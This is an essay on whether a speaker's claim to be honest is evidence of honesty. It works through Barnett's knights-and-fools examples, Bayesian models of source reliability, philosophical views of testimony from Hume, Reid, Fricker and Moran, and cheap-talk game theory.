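Claims about oneself break the condition that errors are equally likely in both directions. Barnett shows this with an island that has knights and fools but no knaves. Fools answer at random, so they are right half the time. A visitor, Carol, meets an islander, A, and asks him whether another islander, B, is a knight. A and B are each equally likely to be a knight or a fool. A says that B is a knight. Carol then asks A whether he is a knight himself, and he says yes.

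Carol should be 75% confident that B is a knight, but only 67% confident that A is. If she questioned 100 knights and 100 fools about themselves, all the knights and 50 of the fools would say "I am a knight". Of those 150 islanders, 100 would be knights, or 67%.

To get the figure for B, imagine 400 pairs of islanders, in which A answers a question about B. There are four equally common combinations:

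- A and B are both knights. All 100 of these As call B a knight.
- A is a knight and B is a fool. None of them does.
- A is a fool and B is a knight. Fifty of them do.
- A and B are both fools. Fifty of them do.

In total 200 As call B a knight, and they are right in 150 cases, or three quarters.

The islanders' answers are right 75% of the time, whether they are about themselves or each other, but the mistakes differ. A fool who is wrong about someone else may call a fool a knight or a knight a fool, while a fool who is wrong about himself always calls himself a knight. All the errors about oneself therefore fall among the favourable answers, which makes those answers less trustworthy. Barnett calls this selection bias, and it doesn't depend on vanity, since the fools on this island have no wish to look good.

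Barnett notes that people may overrate their own abilities, but he leaves this out of the calculation. Including it would make the claim weaker evidence. If fools called themselves knights 90% of the time rather than 50%, the likelihood ratio of the claim would fall from 2 to about 1.1, and Carol's confidence that A is a knight would rise only from 50% to 53%.

On Barnett's original island, A's claim about himself should also make Carol trust his other answers more. Once she is two thirds confident that he is a knight, his expected reliability rises from 75% to 83%, so her confidence that B is a knight should rise to 83% too. If the man at the bus stop were an islander, saying "I always tell the truth" would make his directions more credible by the same amount.

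She couldn't learn much more by asking him to repeat it, because people try to be consistent. Someone who has just said that he is honest will almost certainly say so again, whether or not it is true, so the second statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Repetition would help if he were a fool who tossed a new coin for each answer. Such a fool would say "I am a knight" ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, so asking ten times would expose nearly all of them.

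### How the comparison depends on the starting point

A claim about oneself isn't always weaker evidence than a claim about something else. On the island of knights and fools, "I am a knight" has a likelihood ratio of 2 regardless of how many fools there are, because every knight says it and half of fools do. The ratio for a claim about an unrelated matter depends on the prior probability that the speaker is a knight.

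| Chance that A is a knight | A's expected reliability | Ratio for "I am a knight" | Ratio for an unrelated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 33% | 67% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 75% | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 90% | 2 | 9 |

The two ratios are equal when A's expected reliability is 2/3. Below that, his claim about himself is the stronger evidence. If he is almost certainly a fool, his opinion about B is little better than a coin toss, but his claim to be a knight still rules out that he is one of the half of fools who would have answered "no". This doesn't make him trustworthy. If he had a 10% chance of being a knight before he made the claim, he has only an 18% chance after it.

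Barnett instead says that a source's claim about itself and its claim about another source are equally strong evidence when the source's expected reliability is 5/6, and that selection bias helps the self-claim above that point. His own formulas imply otherwise. Suppose that A and B each have an 80% chance of being a knight, so that A's expected reliability is 90%. A's claim to be a knight raises the chance that he is one to 89%, while his claim that B is a knight raises B's chance to 97%. Barnett's general inequality correctly puts the point of equal strength at a one-in-three chance of being a knight, which is an expected reliability of 2/3, but the inequality sign is reversed.

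### Admissions

The same selection bias makes an unfavourable statement more credible when it is about oneself than when it is about somebody else. Of the 200 islanders that Carol could question about themselves, 50 would say "I am a fool", and all 50 would be right, because a knight would never say it. If A says that B is a fool, he is right only three times in four.

An admission is conclusive on this island only because knights are perfect. Suppose that there are two equally common types of source, one right 90% of the time and the other right 60% of the time, and that each is as accurate about its own type as about anything else. The three kinds of statement then compare as follows:

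- A source that claims to be the better type is the better type 69% of the time.
- A source that says another source is the worse type is right 75% of the time.
- A source that admits to being the worse type is right 86% of the time.

The calculation assumes that nobody gains by confessing, but people sometimes admit to a small fault so that listeners will believe them about a larger matter. A car dealer might point out a scratch on the door and then say that the engine is perfect. Reliable and unreliable dealers may both do this, so the buyer shouldn't treat the admission as strong evidence about the engine. An admission that puts the sale at risk, like the one about the failing gearbox, deserves much more weight.

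An admission can also make a source less useful. Once Carol knows A is a fool, she knows his other answers are guesses, and she should ignore them.

### Sources that are usually wrong

Unlike a fool's answers, a knave's answers are connected with the truth, because they are always wrong. Adding knaves to the island considerably changes the value of an islander's claim to be honest as evidence.

Suppose that A is equally likely to be a knight, a fool or a knave, with reliability 100%, 50% or 0% respectively. His expected reliability is 50%. Carol asks whether he is 100% reliable, and he says yes. A knight or a knave would always say yes, but a fool would say yes only half the time. The probabilities that he is a knight, a fool or a knave are now in the ratio 1 to ½ to 1, so they are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5.

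The claim raises the chance that A is a knight from 33% to 40%, with a likelihood ratio of 4/3. But it raises the chance that he is a knave by the same amount, so his expected reliability is still 50%, and Carol should give his directions no more weight than before. A statement can therefore be evidence that a source is perfectly reliable without making the source's other statements more credible.

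The two effects cancel only because knights and knaves are equally common. Otherwise, the claim moves A's expected reliability further from 50%, because it makes him less likely to be a fool. If 60% of islanders are knights, 30% are fools and 10% are knaves, the claim raises A's expected reliability from 75% to 79%. If the shares of knights and knaves are swapped, the claim lowers it from 25% to 21%, so it is evidence against his reliability.

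Barnett shows that almost any favourable statement a source could make about itself has the same limitation when the listener considers high and low reliability equally likely. He gives an odd exception, in which a source is equally likely to be 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% or 0% reliable and says that its reliability is 100%, 80% or 0%. A source that was always wrong couldn't say this, because it would be true. The statement therefore rules out 0% reliability, and the expected reliability rises from 50% to about 63%. Real sources rarely describe themselves this way.

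### Liars who choose when to lie

A knave lies even when the truth would suit him better, so a visitor who identifies one can reverse his answers and learn as much from him as from a knight. Most dishonest people lie only when it suits them. A swindler says he is honest, as a knave would, and tells the truth about the time and the weather, but he lies about the investment he is selling.

When a source is asked whether it is honest, a yes is no evidence of honesty if everyone says yes, but the likelihood ratio is slightly above 1 if some dishonest people avoid the question. Suppose that all honest people say yes and 80% of dishonest people do. The ratio is then 1.25, and a listener who began 50% confident that the source was honest should move to 56%. A penalty for false claims would raise the ratio further by making more dishonest people avoid the question.

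The ratio can also fall below 1, especially for remarks that nobody asked for. An honest person may not think to mention honesty, while a swindler may have learned that it reassures people. Suppose 10% of honest sellers and 30% of swindlers volunteer that they are honest. The ratio is then 1/3, and a customer who was 80% confident that a seller was honest should drop to 57% on hearing the remark. So the view that a claim of honesty is evidence is consistent with the common suspicion of people who make such claims, though whether that suspicion is right has to be measured.

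### Two models of source reliability

A listener usually has to judge both whether a claim is true and whether its source is reliable at the same time. If a stranger tells her something implausible, she may come to think it a little more likely and the stranger less reliable. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the two most prominent Bayesian models of this process in epistemology.

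The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published their model in 2003. In it, a source is either perfectly reliable or unreliable. An unreliable source answers at random, saying "yes" with probability a, called the randomization parameter. When a is ½, the sources are just like knights and fools. In that case, suppose a listener gives a source a 50% chance of being reliable, and it affirms a claim she thought had a 10% chance of being true. Her confidence in the claim rises to 25%, and her confidence that the source is reliable falls to 17%.

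Erik Olsson's 2011 model allows any reliability from 0 to 100%. The listener starts with a probability for each level of reliability and updates them all when she hears a claim. In the comparison by Merdes and colleagues, she starts moderately trusting. The probability she gives each level is proportional to the level itself, so 90% is nine times as likely as 10%, and the average is 67%. If the source makes the same improbable claim, her confidence in the claim rises from 10% to 18%, and her average estimate of the source's reliability falls from 67% to 55%. This average has the same role as Barnett's expected reliability.

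The models differ most when a source contradicts itself. If it says yes, no and then yes to the same question, a listener who follows Bovens and Hartmann's model concludes that it is guessing, because reliable sources in that model never make mistakes. She ignores all three answers and returns to her original belief about the question. Under Olsson's model, the source may just be right most of the time. His model also allows for sources that are usually wrong, which Bovens and Hartmann's basic version leaves out.

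In experiments, people judge claims by their source and sources by their claims, as the models require. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants thought better of a source after it made a claim they expected. Unexpected claims lowered their opinion of the source in one experiment, but the evidence was inconclusive in another. Participants could also treat a source's claim as evidence against that claim, and on the whole the results were closer to Olsson's model.

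Both models assume that a source's reliability is independent of whether its claim is true. This is sensible for a claim about vaccines, since the facts about vaccines don't determine whether a stranger is reliable. The assumption fails for a self-attestation, because that claim is about the source's reliability. A listener can still use the models' assumptions about how sources answer, but she has to redo the calculation.

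Under Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, a reliable source always says that it is reliable, and an unreliable one says so with probability a. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/a, which is 2 when a is ½, as on the island, and 1 when unreliable sources always say they are reliable. Under Olsson's assumptions, a source that is right 10% of the time would falsely say "I am right more often than not" 90% of the time, as often as a source that is right 90% of the time would truthfully say it. The statement therefore mostly counts against sources in the middle of the range, and it raises the moderately trusting listener's average estimate of the source's reliability only from 67% to 69%.

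Both models treat reliability as a single quantity. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a more recent Bayesian model of how people judge political sources, treats bias and expertise separately. Under such a model, a listener could accept that a politician means what she says about a policy without raising their estimate of how much she knows about it.

### Judging a source by its claims or by the results

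Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, compare ways of estimating how reliable a source is. In outcome-based updating, the listener waits to find out what was true and counts how often the source was right. People can assess a pregnancy test this way because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. In expectation-based updating, the listener never finds out what was true, so she raises her estimate of the source when its claims fit what she already believes and lowers it when they don't.

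*Knowledge through social networks* points out that a listener who can't check outcomes also has the simpler option of assuming that an unknown source is moderately reliable, say right 66% of the time. This is reasonable because people wouldn't bother to communicate unless others were right more often than wrong.

Expectation-based updating sounds more intelligent than a fixed assumption, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose that the moderately trusting listener from Olsson's model has no opinion about whether a company is solvent. A man who always lies about it tells her three times that it is. If she updates after each statement, treating her latest beliefs as a fresh starting point, the figures are as follows:

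- After one statement, she is 67% confident that the company is solvent. Her estimate of the man's reliability is still 67%, because she had no expectation for his claim to fit.
- After two, she is 80% confident. His second claim fitted her new belief, so her estimate of his reliability is 70%.
- After three, she is 90% confident, and her estimate of his reliability is 75%.

The company is insolvent. She is now nearly sure of something false and trusts the man more for saying it, because she has been testing his statements against a belief she got from him.

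Part of the error comes from considering the statements one at a time. After the first statement, her opinion of the company and her opinion of the man depend on each other, and treating them as independent counts some of the evidence twice. If she had considered the three statements together, she would still have believed the liar, but she would have been 80% confident in the company's solvency rather than 90%.

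Simulations suggest that the problem is general. Hahn and colleagues gave simulated listeners ten reports from a single source about whether a hypothesis was true, and measured how far their final beliefs were from the truth. They varied the source's real reliability, from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and how often hypotheses were true, and ran each combination 1,000 times. Some listeners updated their trust by Olsson's model, while others kept it fixed at 66%. Merdes and colleagues later added a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that took the reports one at a time.

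When the listeners began with no opinion about the hypothesis, all three methods were about equally accurate, so revising one's trust gave almost no advantage over keeping it fixed. None of the methods worked well with sources that were wrong more often than right, even though Olsson's model can represent such sources. A listener who starts with moderate trust sees consistent answers and has no sign that they are false.

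The researchers then gave the listeners independent knowledge of how often hypotheses of this kind were true. Those using Olsson's model got better at recognising misleading sources, but still made large errors in many conditions. When the source was very good and nearly all hypotheses were true, or nearly all were false, the extra knowledge made these listeners less accurate, because they relied so heavily on their expectations that they practically ignored the source's reports.

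More reports don't solve the problem either. Suppose a source answers the same question a thousand times and says "yes" 90% of the time. Either it is 90% reliable and the answer is yes, or it is 10% reliable and the answer is no. The answers fit both possibilities equally well. The moderately trusting listener began by thinking the higher rate nine times as likely, so she should end up about 90% confident in "yes". Another thousand answers in the same proportion wouldn't change her confidence. Merdes and colleagues make the general point that the effect of a listener's initial opinion of a source doesn't disappear as its reports accumulate.

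She could settle it by checking some outcomes. If she verifies 20 of a source's claims on similar questions and finds 18 true, her estimate of its reliability rises from 67% to 87%. If she finds only four true, it falls to 26%, and she should treat a "yes" from that source as evidence for "no". The source's own claim to be reliable can't help her tell whether it is right 90% of the time or 10%, because both kinds of source would make that claim equally often.

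### Where the probabilities come from

Critics can object that all these calculations use invented numbers. The traveller does not know what share of honest strangers announce their honesty at bus stops. Two careful listeners could make different guesses, apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions. Merdes and colleagues cite James Hawthorne's similar point about science, that Bayesian accounts of how evidence supports a theory rely on scientists agreeing about the likelihoods.

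Ignorance doesn't justify setting the ratio at 1 either. Suppose a listener is sure that 10% of honest people volunteer the remark, but thinks the figure for dishonest people is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. Although the two possible ratios, 2 and ½, seem to balance, she should average the probabilities rather than the ratios. This gives 12.5% for dishonest people, so the ratio is 10/12.5, or 0.8, and the remark counts slightly against the speaker.

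The objection is a good reason not to put much trust in a precise figure, but a rough one is often enough. A listener who was 50% confident in a speaker's honesty, and who thinks the ratio lies between 0.8 and 1.5, should end up between 44% and 60% confident. If her decision doesn't depend on where in that range she falls, she doesn't need to narrow it.

A buyer can also work backwards from her decision. Suppose she is 75% confident that a seller is honest and wants to be 90% confident before she pays a deposit on the car. Her odds need to rise from 3:1 to 9:1, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. "You can trust me" would be enough only if honest sellers were at least three times as likely to say it as dishonest ones. Even without knowing the exact figures, she may be confident that the difference isn't that large, in which case she should have a mechanic look at the car.

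## The view that a speaker's word should be taken on trust

The traveller at the bus stop cannot easily check the directions she is given, as a car buyer can check a seller's claims by hiring a mechanic, and most people would just follow them. Some philosophers think she has a right to do so even without evidence that the man is reliable, because people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. If they are right, she can apparently believe "I always tell the truth" in the same way, without working out a likelihood ratio.

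### Hume and Reid

David Hume thought that we need grounds for trusting a speaker. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he wrote that our confidence in witnesses comes only from having observed their truthfulness and "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". If he is right, the traveller may follow the man's directions because many strangers have given her directions before and they were usually correct. Philosophers call this position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference.

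Thomas Reid thought that people trust a speaker before they have any evidence that the speaker is reliable. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he described a natural tendency to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a matching tendency to believe what others say, the principle of credulity. His evidence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, was that small children are the most trusting and become more cautious with experience. If people learned to trust from experience, their trust should instead grow as they got older.

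This shows at most how people come to trust each other, and a natural tendency to trust can still mislead them. Later philosophers have argued that people also have a right to trust. Tyler Burge proposed in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person may accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Defenders of this view often compare testimony with memory. A man who remembers eating cereal this morning can believe he ate it without first collecting evidence that his memory is good.

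### Arguments for default trust and for independent grounds

The best argument for default trust is that nobody has checked enough testimony to satisfy Hume. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out in *Testimony* (1992) that many people have never seen a baby born, and that most have never examined the circulation of the blood or made the observations showing that the stars are immensely distant. They rely on what others have told them about these things. To find out whether people generally speak the truth, a person would have to check reports on history, medicine and much else herself, and nobody has the time or equipment to do that. She could ask Bill whether Alice's reports are accurate, but then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she needs a reason to trust Bill. Coady concluded that Hume's requirement must be wrong, because people would know very little if it were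 correct, and they plainly know a great deal.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, accepts that nobody can show from scratch that testimony in general is reliable, but denies that anyone needs to. A listener only needs grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement. Someone with a terrible record on other matters can still be right about what he had for breakfast. She thinks a listener can often judge a speaker's sincerity and competence from his manner, his circumstances and the topic.

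Fricker argues against default trust on the grounds that anyone who understands what an assertion is also knows that speakers lie and make mistakes, on some subjects quite often. If a significant share of statements are false, it is unreasonable to conclude that a statement is true just because somebody made it. She calls a general right to do so "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". Critics of default trust often give the example of an anonymous blogger on an unfamiliar website. The reader has no reason to doubt the blogger, but it seems irresponsible to believe the post for that reason alone.

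Fricker asks listeners to monitor speakers for signs of insincerity, but not to investigate everyone they meet. If they are alert and notice no such signs, they may take the speaker to be sincere. She wants them to be like a ticket inspector who lets nearly everyone through but glances at each ticket and stops anyone whose ticket looks wrong, rather than one who waves people past without looking. Fricker also lets listeners assume that a speaker is competent on subjects that people are nearly always right about, such as where they work or familiar objects in front of them. On harder subjects, listeners need to know something about the speaker's abilities.

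One objection is that small children can't meet even this requirement, although they surely learn things from their parents. Fricker later exempted them. A more damaging objection applies to adults. Some philosophers cite evidence from social psychology that people are bad at telling when a statement is false, which would make monitoring far less useful than Fricker supposes. Suppose a listener becomes suspicious at 30% of lies and 20% of sincere statements. If she was 50% confident that a speaker was sincere and he doesn't arouse her suspicion, her confidence should rise only to about 53%, because 80% of sincere statements and 70% of lies would leave her equally unsuspicious.

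If people are that poor at monitoring, most of an adult's grounds for believing a stranger must come from what she knows about the topic and the situation. The traveller knows, for example, that people who live in a town can usually find its hospital and that few would want to send a visitor the wrong way. So she can follow the directions on either view.

### Why directions are different from a claim of honesty

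On either view, it seems at first that she can also believe what the man says about himself. "I always tell the truth" is intelligible and he presents it as true, which is all Burge's principle requires when there is no reason to doubt the claim. On Fricker's view, a listener may assume that a speaker is sincere if she notices nothing wrong, and that he is competent about basic facts of his own life. Whether he tells lies seems to be one of those facts.

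Suppose a man gives a woman directions and tells her, "I always tell the truth." If she takes people's word by default, she can believe the directions without that remark. If she accepts the remark by default and then feels surer of the directions because an honest man gave them, she has used the same presumption twice and has no more evidence about the road than before.

There is also reason to think the presumption is weaker for claims of honesty. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends default acceptance mainly for simple information, such as the time, the weather or directions, which the speaker easily knows and has little motive to falsify, and it makes an exception for self-serving statements. Paul Faulkner, whose book is the subject of *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), argues that listeners have no general entitlement to believe testimony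 because their interests and the speaker's can diverge. A dishonest speaker nearly always gains something by being thought honest, whereas a stranger usually gains nothing by misdirecting a traveller.

People also eventually find out whether directions were right. If strangers mostly sent travellers the wrong way, travellers would stop asking. Travellers still ask, which is some evidence that directions are usually good. Claims of honesty aren't tested in this way. A traveller who reaches the hospital learns that the man was right about the road, but she doesn't compare men who called themselves honest with men who said nothing about it.

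Coady also defended default trust by arguing that people could not understand each other's reports unless many of them were true. A child could hardly learn the word "left" if adults used it indiscriminately for left and right. This argument supports trusting directions more than it supports trusting claims of honesty, because children could still learn the word "honest" from what people said about each other, even if every liar in town called himself honest.

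Fricker's account contains another difficulty for the claim "I am honest". She wants to separate the evidence that a speaker is trustworthy from other evidence that his statement is true. This is easy when a man gives directions to a hospital, because someone can know where the hospital is without knowing whether he is trustworthy. But it is hard when he says he is honest, because anyone who knew that this was true would have an excellent reason to think he was sincere in saying it.

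### When someone has questioned the speaker's honesty

Reid thought that people are right to believe what others tell them, but he found it ridiculous to settle a doubt about a man's honesty by asking the man. These opinions are consistent because his principle of credulity allows for exceptions. According to Reid, judgement inclines towards belief "when there is nothing put into the opposite scale". A doubt about the man's honesty counts as something in that scale, so the listener can no longer believe him by default, even when he defends his own honesty.

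Whether this reply works depends on how much it takes to end the presumption. Fricker distinguishes strong evidence that a speaker is untrustworthy from a circumstance that only raises a question about it. If only strong evidence ends the presumption, then it still applies to a man accused without proof, and the listener may ask him whether he is honest and believe his answer, which is what Reid ridiculed. To stand by his remark, Reid has to say that a serious question about the man's trustworthiness is enough to end the presumption.

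This weakens the right to trust, since a listener loses it whenever she has a real reason to be unsure of the speaker. Fricker argues that if the listener must also watch for such reasons, the right hardly differs from a requirement to assess every speaker. Reid could reply that most people usually have no such reason. That seems true of a traveller asking for directions, but much less true of a customer listening to a salesman.

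He also needs to explain why an unproved accusation should count for more than the accused man's denial. Suppose the traveller is 90% confident that the man is honest, and a shopkeeper calls out, "Don't listen to him, he sends everyone the wrong way." If people say this sort of thing about one honest man in a hundred and one dishonest man in five, the likelihood ratio is 1/20, and her confidence should drop to 31%. The man replies, "I'm an honest man", as either kind of man probably would, so her confidence stays at 31%.

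Default trust applies to the shopkeeper too, and he and the man can't both be right. But the man's denial relies on the presumption that he is honest, which the shopkeeper has challenged. The shopkeeper's warning doesn't rely on the man's honesty. The traveller can still discount the warning if she has a reason to, such as knowing that the shopkeeper sells maps.

The traveller may still believe the man at the bus stop by default, because nobody had accused him of lying when he said that he always told the truth. But if the remark itself makes her seriously wonder why he thought it necessary, she may no longer take his word on trust.

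### Telling as giving an assurance

So far, both sides have mostly discussed how likely a speaker's words are to be true. Some philosophers think this leaves out what a speaker does by telling someone something. Richard Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of what he says, and that this gives the listener a different kind of reason to believe it from ordinary evidence. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

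A footprint, by contrast, is evidence that someone walked past, whatever that person believed or wanted others to think. *Understanding that We're Getting Told*, a response to Moran, quotes his similar comparison of a photograph with a sketch. A photograph can show what happened even if the photographer misunderstood the scene, whereas someone looking at a sketch depends on what the artist believed.

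Moran distinguishes believing a statement from believing the speaker. If the traveller believes the statement, she treats the man's words as evidence, like a footprint, and asks how often men like him say such things when they are true. If she believes the man, she accepts that he has vouched for the road.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the act more exactly. He distinguishes telling a person something from merely asserting it where she can hear. On his analysis, a speaker who tells a listener that it is noon intends three things:

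1. The listener is to gain access to a reason for believing that it is noon.
2. She is to recognise that he intends this.
3. She is to gain access to the reason directly from recognising his intention, rather than from evidence that he is reliable.

The speaker can carry out this act even if the listener doesn't trust him, just as a host can invite a guest who declines. But she gets the reason only if she trusts him. Even then, she may not believe that it is noon, perhaps because she can see that his watch has stopped.

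Hinchman illustrates the difference with a couple, Stephen and Anna, leaving her parents' house. Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother but expects a row if he tells her so. Instead he remarks, as if to himself, that some of the things said that evening seemed a bit cruel. Anna may learn what he thinks and even come to agree, but he hasn't invited her to take his word for anything, so she can't demand that he justify his view as she could have if he had told her directly.

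The idea owes something to J. L. Austin, who compared telling people things with promising. If someone promises to lend you money, you can make plans that depend on it, and he is answerable if he lets you down. Austin thought that someone who says he knows something may likewise be responsible for getting the listener into trouble.

### What "trust me" adds

If every sincere telling already carries this responsibility, saying "trust me" or "I give you my word" seems to add nothing. The man at the bus stop vouched for the road when he told the traveller to take it. If people took on responsibility only by saying "trust me", they would take on none in ordinary conversation, and the assurance view would be false.

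Hinchman thinks that a similar phrase, "I tell you", means roughly the same as "by God", so it adds emphasis but doesn't create an assurance. His example is a speaker who says that the Liar Paradox is older than the listener supposes, but adds, "don't take my word for it", and names an ancient author to consult. Even if this speaker had also said "I tell you", he would still have withdrawn his invitation to trust him, since he has sent the listener elsewhere for a reason to believe the claim.

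A phrase like "trust me" can be useful when the listener isn't sure whether the speaker is offering an assurance. Suppose a man giving directions mutters, "Left, I think. Or was that the old hospital?" and then says, "No, it's left, you can take my word for it." The last phrase makes clear that he is no longer thinking aloud but vouching for an answer. It cancels his earlier hesitation, but it doesn't make him more answerable than someone who says "left" without hesitating.

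A speaker may also say "trust me" to make it awkward for the listener to refuse to believe him. Hinchman notes that a speaker can reasonably feel slighted when a listener who has no reason to doubt his watch or his sources refuses to take his word. A listener who wants to avoid offending him may then go along with a statement she would otherwise have checked, but her wish to be polite is no reason to think he is telling the truth.

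Unlike "trust me", "I always tell the truth" is itself a statement, so the man also takes responsibility for its truth. Hinchman holds that a listener who has taken a speaker's word can go back to him for reasons if somebody challenges her. Someone who has said that it is raining can usually answer, "I just looked." The man at the bus stop can't support his claim to be honest so easily. He could name people who have dealt with him for years, but then the traveller would be relying on them instead.

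The statement may even undermine itself. Hinchman imagines a colleague who walks up in a corridor and announces what consciousness is. Saying it so flatly shows that she doesn't realise how hard the question is, which gives the listener a reason not to trust her on it. Similarly, if the man means that everything he says is accurate, he shows that he hasn't considered how often people are honestly mistaken.

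### Lackey's objection

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised a well-known objection to the assurance view in *Learning from Words* (2008). A speaker can sincerely invite trust, and a listener can accept, even when the speaker is hopelessly unreliable. The man at the bus stop, for example, might confuse left and right without ever having noticed. He means well and takes full responsibility for his answer, and the traveller trusts him. His answer has all the elements of an assurance, but it gives her no good reason to believe that the hospital is on the left.

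Defenders could say that an assurance gives a good reason only if the speaker is reliable. But Lackey argues that the assurance then seems to add nothing beyond the speaker's reliability. Suppose another visitor, sitting unnoticed behind the bus shelter, overhears the directions. The man has given him no assurance, because he wasn't speaking to him. If the visitor and the traveller know the same things about the man and the town, it is hard to see why she has a better reason than the visitor does to take the road on the left.

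Hinchman's account already answers the first part of the objection. He holds that trust gives a listener no reason to believe a speaker if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of untrustworthiness that the listener ought to have. Similarly, Moran holds that a speaker who gives an assurance presents his statement as a reason for belief, but that whether it is a good reason depends on further facts about him, such as his knowledge and trustworthiness.

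Hinchman says that the eavesdropper can't rely on the man in the same way as the traveller. The eavesdropper has to reason that the man is trustworthy, that he believes the hospital is on the left, and that it is therefore probably there. The traveller can simply trust him, provided that he is trustworthy and there is no evidence to the contrary.

This answer is convincing about what the man owes each visitor. If he sends them both the wrong way, the traveller can complain that he misled her, while the eavesdropper has much less reason to complain. But being owed the truth doesn't make a listener more likely to get it, and both visitors are equally likely to reach the hospital. An eavesdropper may sometimes even have better evidence than the person addressed. A customer who overhears a car dealer telling his mechanic about a failing gearbox has better evidence than one who hears the dealer's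 sales talk, because the dealer has no reason to deceive his mechanic.

Lackey's objection therefore seems sound if an assurance by itself is supposed to make a statement more probable. The assurance view is more plausible as an account of what listeners may demand from speakers and why a lie is a betrayal.

### Assurances from a speaker whose honesty is in dispute

Suppose a woman finds money missing from a joint account. Her husband says he didn't take it and adds, "I give you my word." If the bank statement shows a transfer to an account in his name, Hinchman's second condition applies, and his word gives her no reason to believe him. If she has found nothing against him, she can still trust him, but his denial had already given her that assurance.

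The defenders' answer to Lackey makes the problem worse in such a case. They concede that an assurance gives a good reason only when the speaker is trustworthy, and the wife is trying to find out whether her husband is trustworthy. Hinchman acknowledges that people who trust someone sometimes have to find out afterwards whether they were right to do so.

Hinchman (2012), in *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?*, points out that someone who trusts a speaker relies specifically on his attitude to her relying on him. A wife who asks her husband whether he has been stealing from her expects him to care that she will act on his answer. If he has been stealing, he evidently doesn't care enough, so in doubting his honesty she also doubts the attitude she would have to rely on.

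She might decide to trust him anyway, hoping he will live up to her trust. Hinchman mentions the familiar idea that trusting people can make them reliable, and an employer who gives a former thief the keys to the shop may be acting on it. This can be a good reason to rely on someone in future, but it can't help the wife with the missing money, since trusting her husband now won't change whether he took it.

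A listener gains something when a speaker gives his word. If he is lying, he has wronged her a second time, and she can hold him to account if she finds out. But this makes his assurance better evidence only if the prospect of being held to account would discourage him from lying, which depends on how likely she is to find out and what he would then lose.

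## The view that the claim counts only when lying is costly

A husband who took the money will give his word as readily as an innocent man if he loses nothing by doing so, and his wife learns nothing from hearing it. Economists therefore ask what a speaker would lose by making a false claim. If dishonest people would lose enough to keep quiet, most people who make the claim are honest, and a listener has reason to believe them.

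### Claims that cost nothing

A message is cheap talk if it costs the same to send whether it is true or false. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains what such messages can achieve using a company, Rayco, that has to give Sally one of two jobs. The demanding job suits someone of high ability, and the undemanding job someone of low ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks it is equally likely to be high or low.

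If Sally would be happy only in the job that suits her, Rayco can ask her which job that is. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would put her in a job she would hate. So talk can be informative even when there is no separate penalty for lying.

But suppose the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. She will say "my ability is high" in either case, so Rayco will learn nothing from it. In Farrell and Rabin's figures, Rayco then does best to give her the undemanding job. If her ability is high, she loses the job that suits her because a less able Sally would have said the same thing.

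Farrell and Rabin call a statement self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only when it is true. They suggest that people judge credibility by asking questions such as, "Why would she want me to think that?" If a climber asks the partner he is tied to whether she can be trusted to hold the rope, her "yes" is close to self-signalling, because a false answer could kill her too. "I am honest" usually isn't self-signalling, because a swindler wants his customer to believe it at least as much as an honest seller does.

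Game theorists call this result a babbling equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. In a babbling equilibrium, the listener ignores what the speaker says, so the speaker may as well say anything, which makes the listener right to ignore him. This can happen even when the speaker and listener want the same thing, but Farrell and Rabin think it would be absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from what the words mean. Babbling is hard to avoid when a liar and an honest person both want to make the same claim.

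### Claims that exaggerate a little

Most people's interests overlap only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who wants the listener to believe something somewhat different from the truth. In equilibrium, such a speaker can convey real information, but in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

A version of Sally's case shows why. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and she wants Rayco to think it is 10 points higher than it is. She doesn't want to exaggerate by more, because she would get work she couldn't do. Rayco can't believe exact figures, since she would add 10 to each. But suppose she can say only "low" (below 30) or "high" (30 or above). Rayco will then estimate her ability at 15 or 65, the middle of each range.

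- If her ability is 20, she would like Rayco to think it is 30. The estimate of 15 is closer to this than 65 is, so she truthfully says "low".
- If her ability is 30, she would like Rayco to think it is 40, which is exactly halfway between 15 and 65, so she doesn't mind which she says.
- If it is any higher, she prefers to say "high", which is true.

The source tells the truth because the only exaggeration available to her is bigger than she wants. If she wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line between messages would keep her honest, and she would be back to babbling, sending messages that carry no information.

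A modest claim about oneself can be believable when the speaker would suffer from being overrated. A translator who says her Portuguese is "good enough for emails" probably doesn't want to have to translate a contract. A swindler has no such reason to be modest, since he wants his customers to think him perfectly honest.

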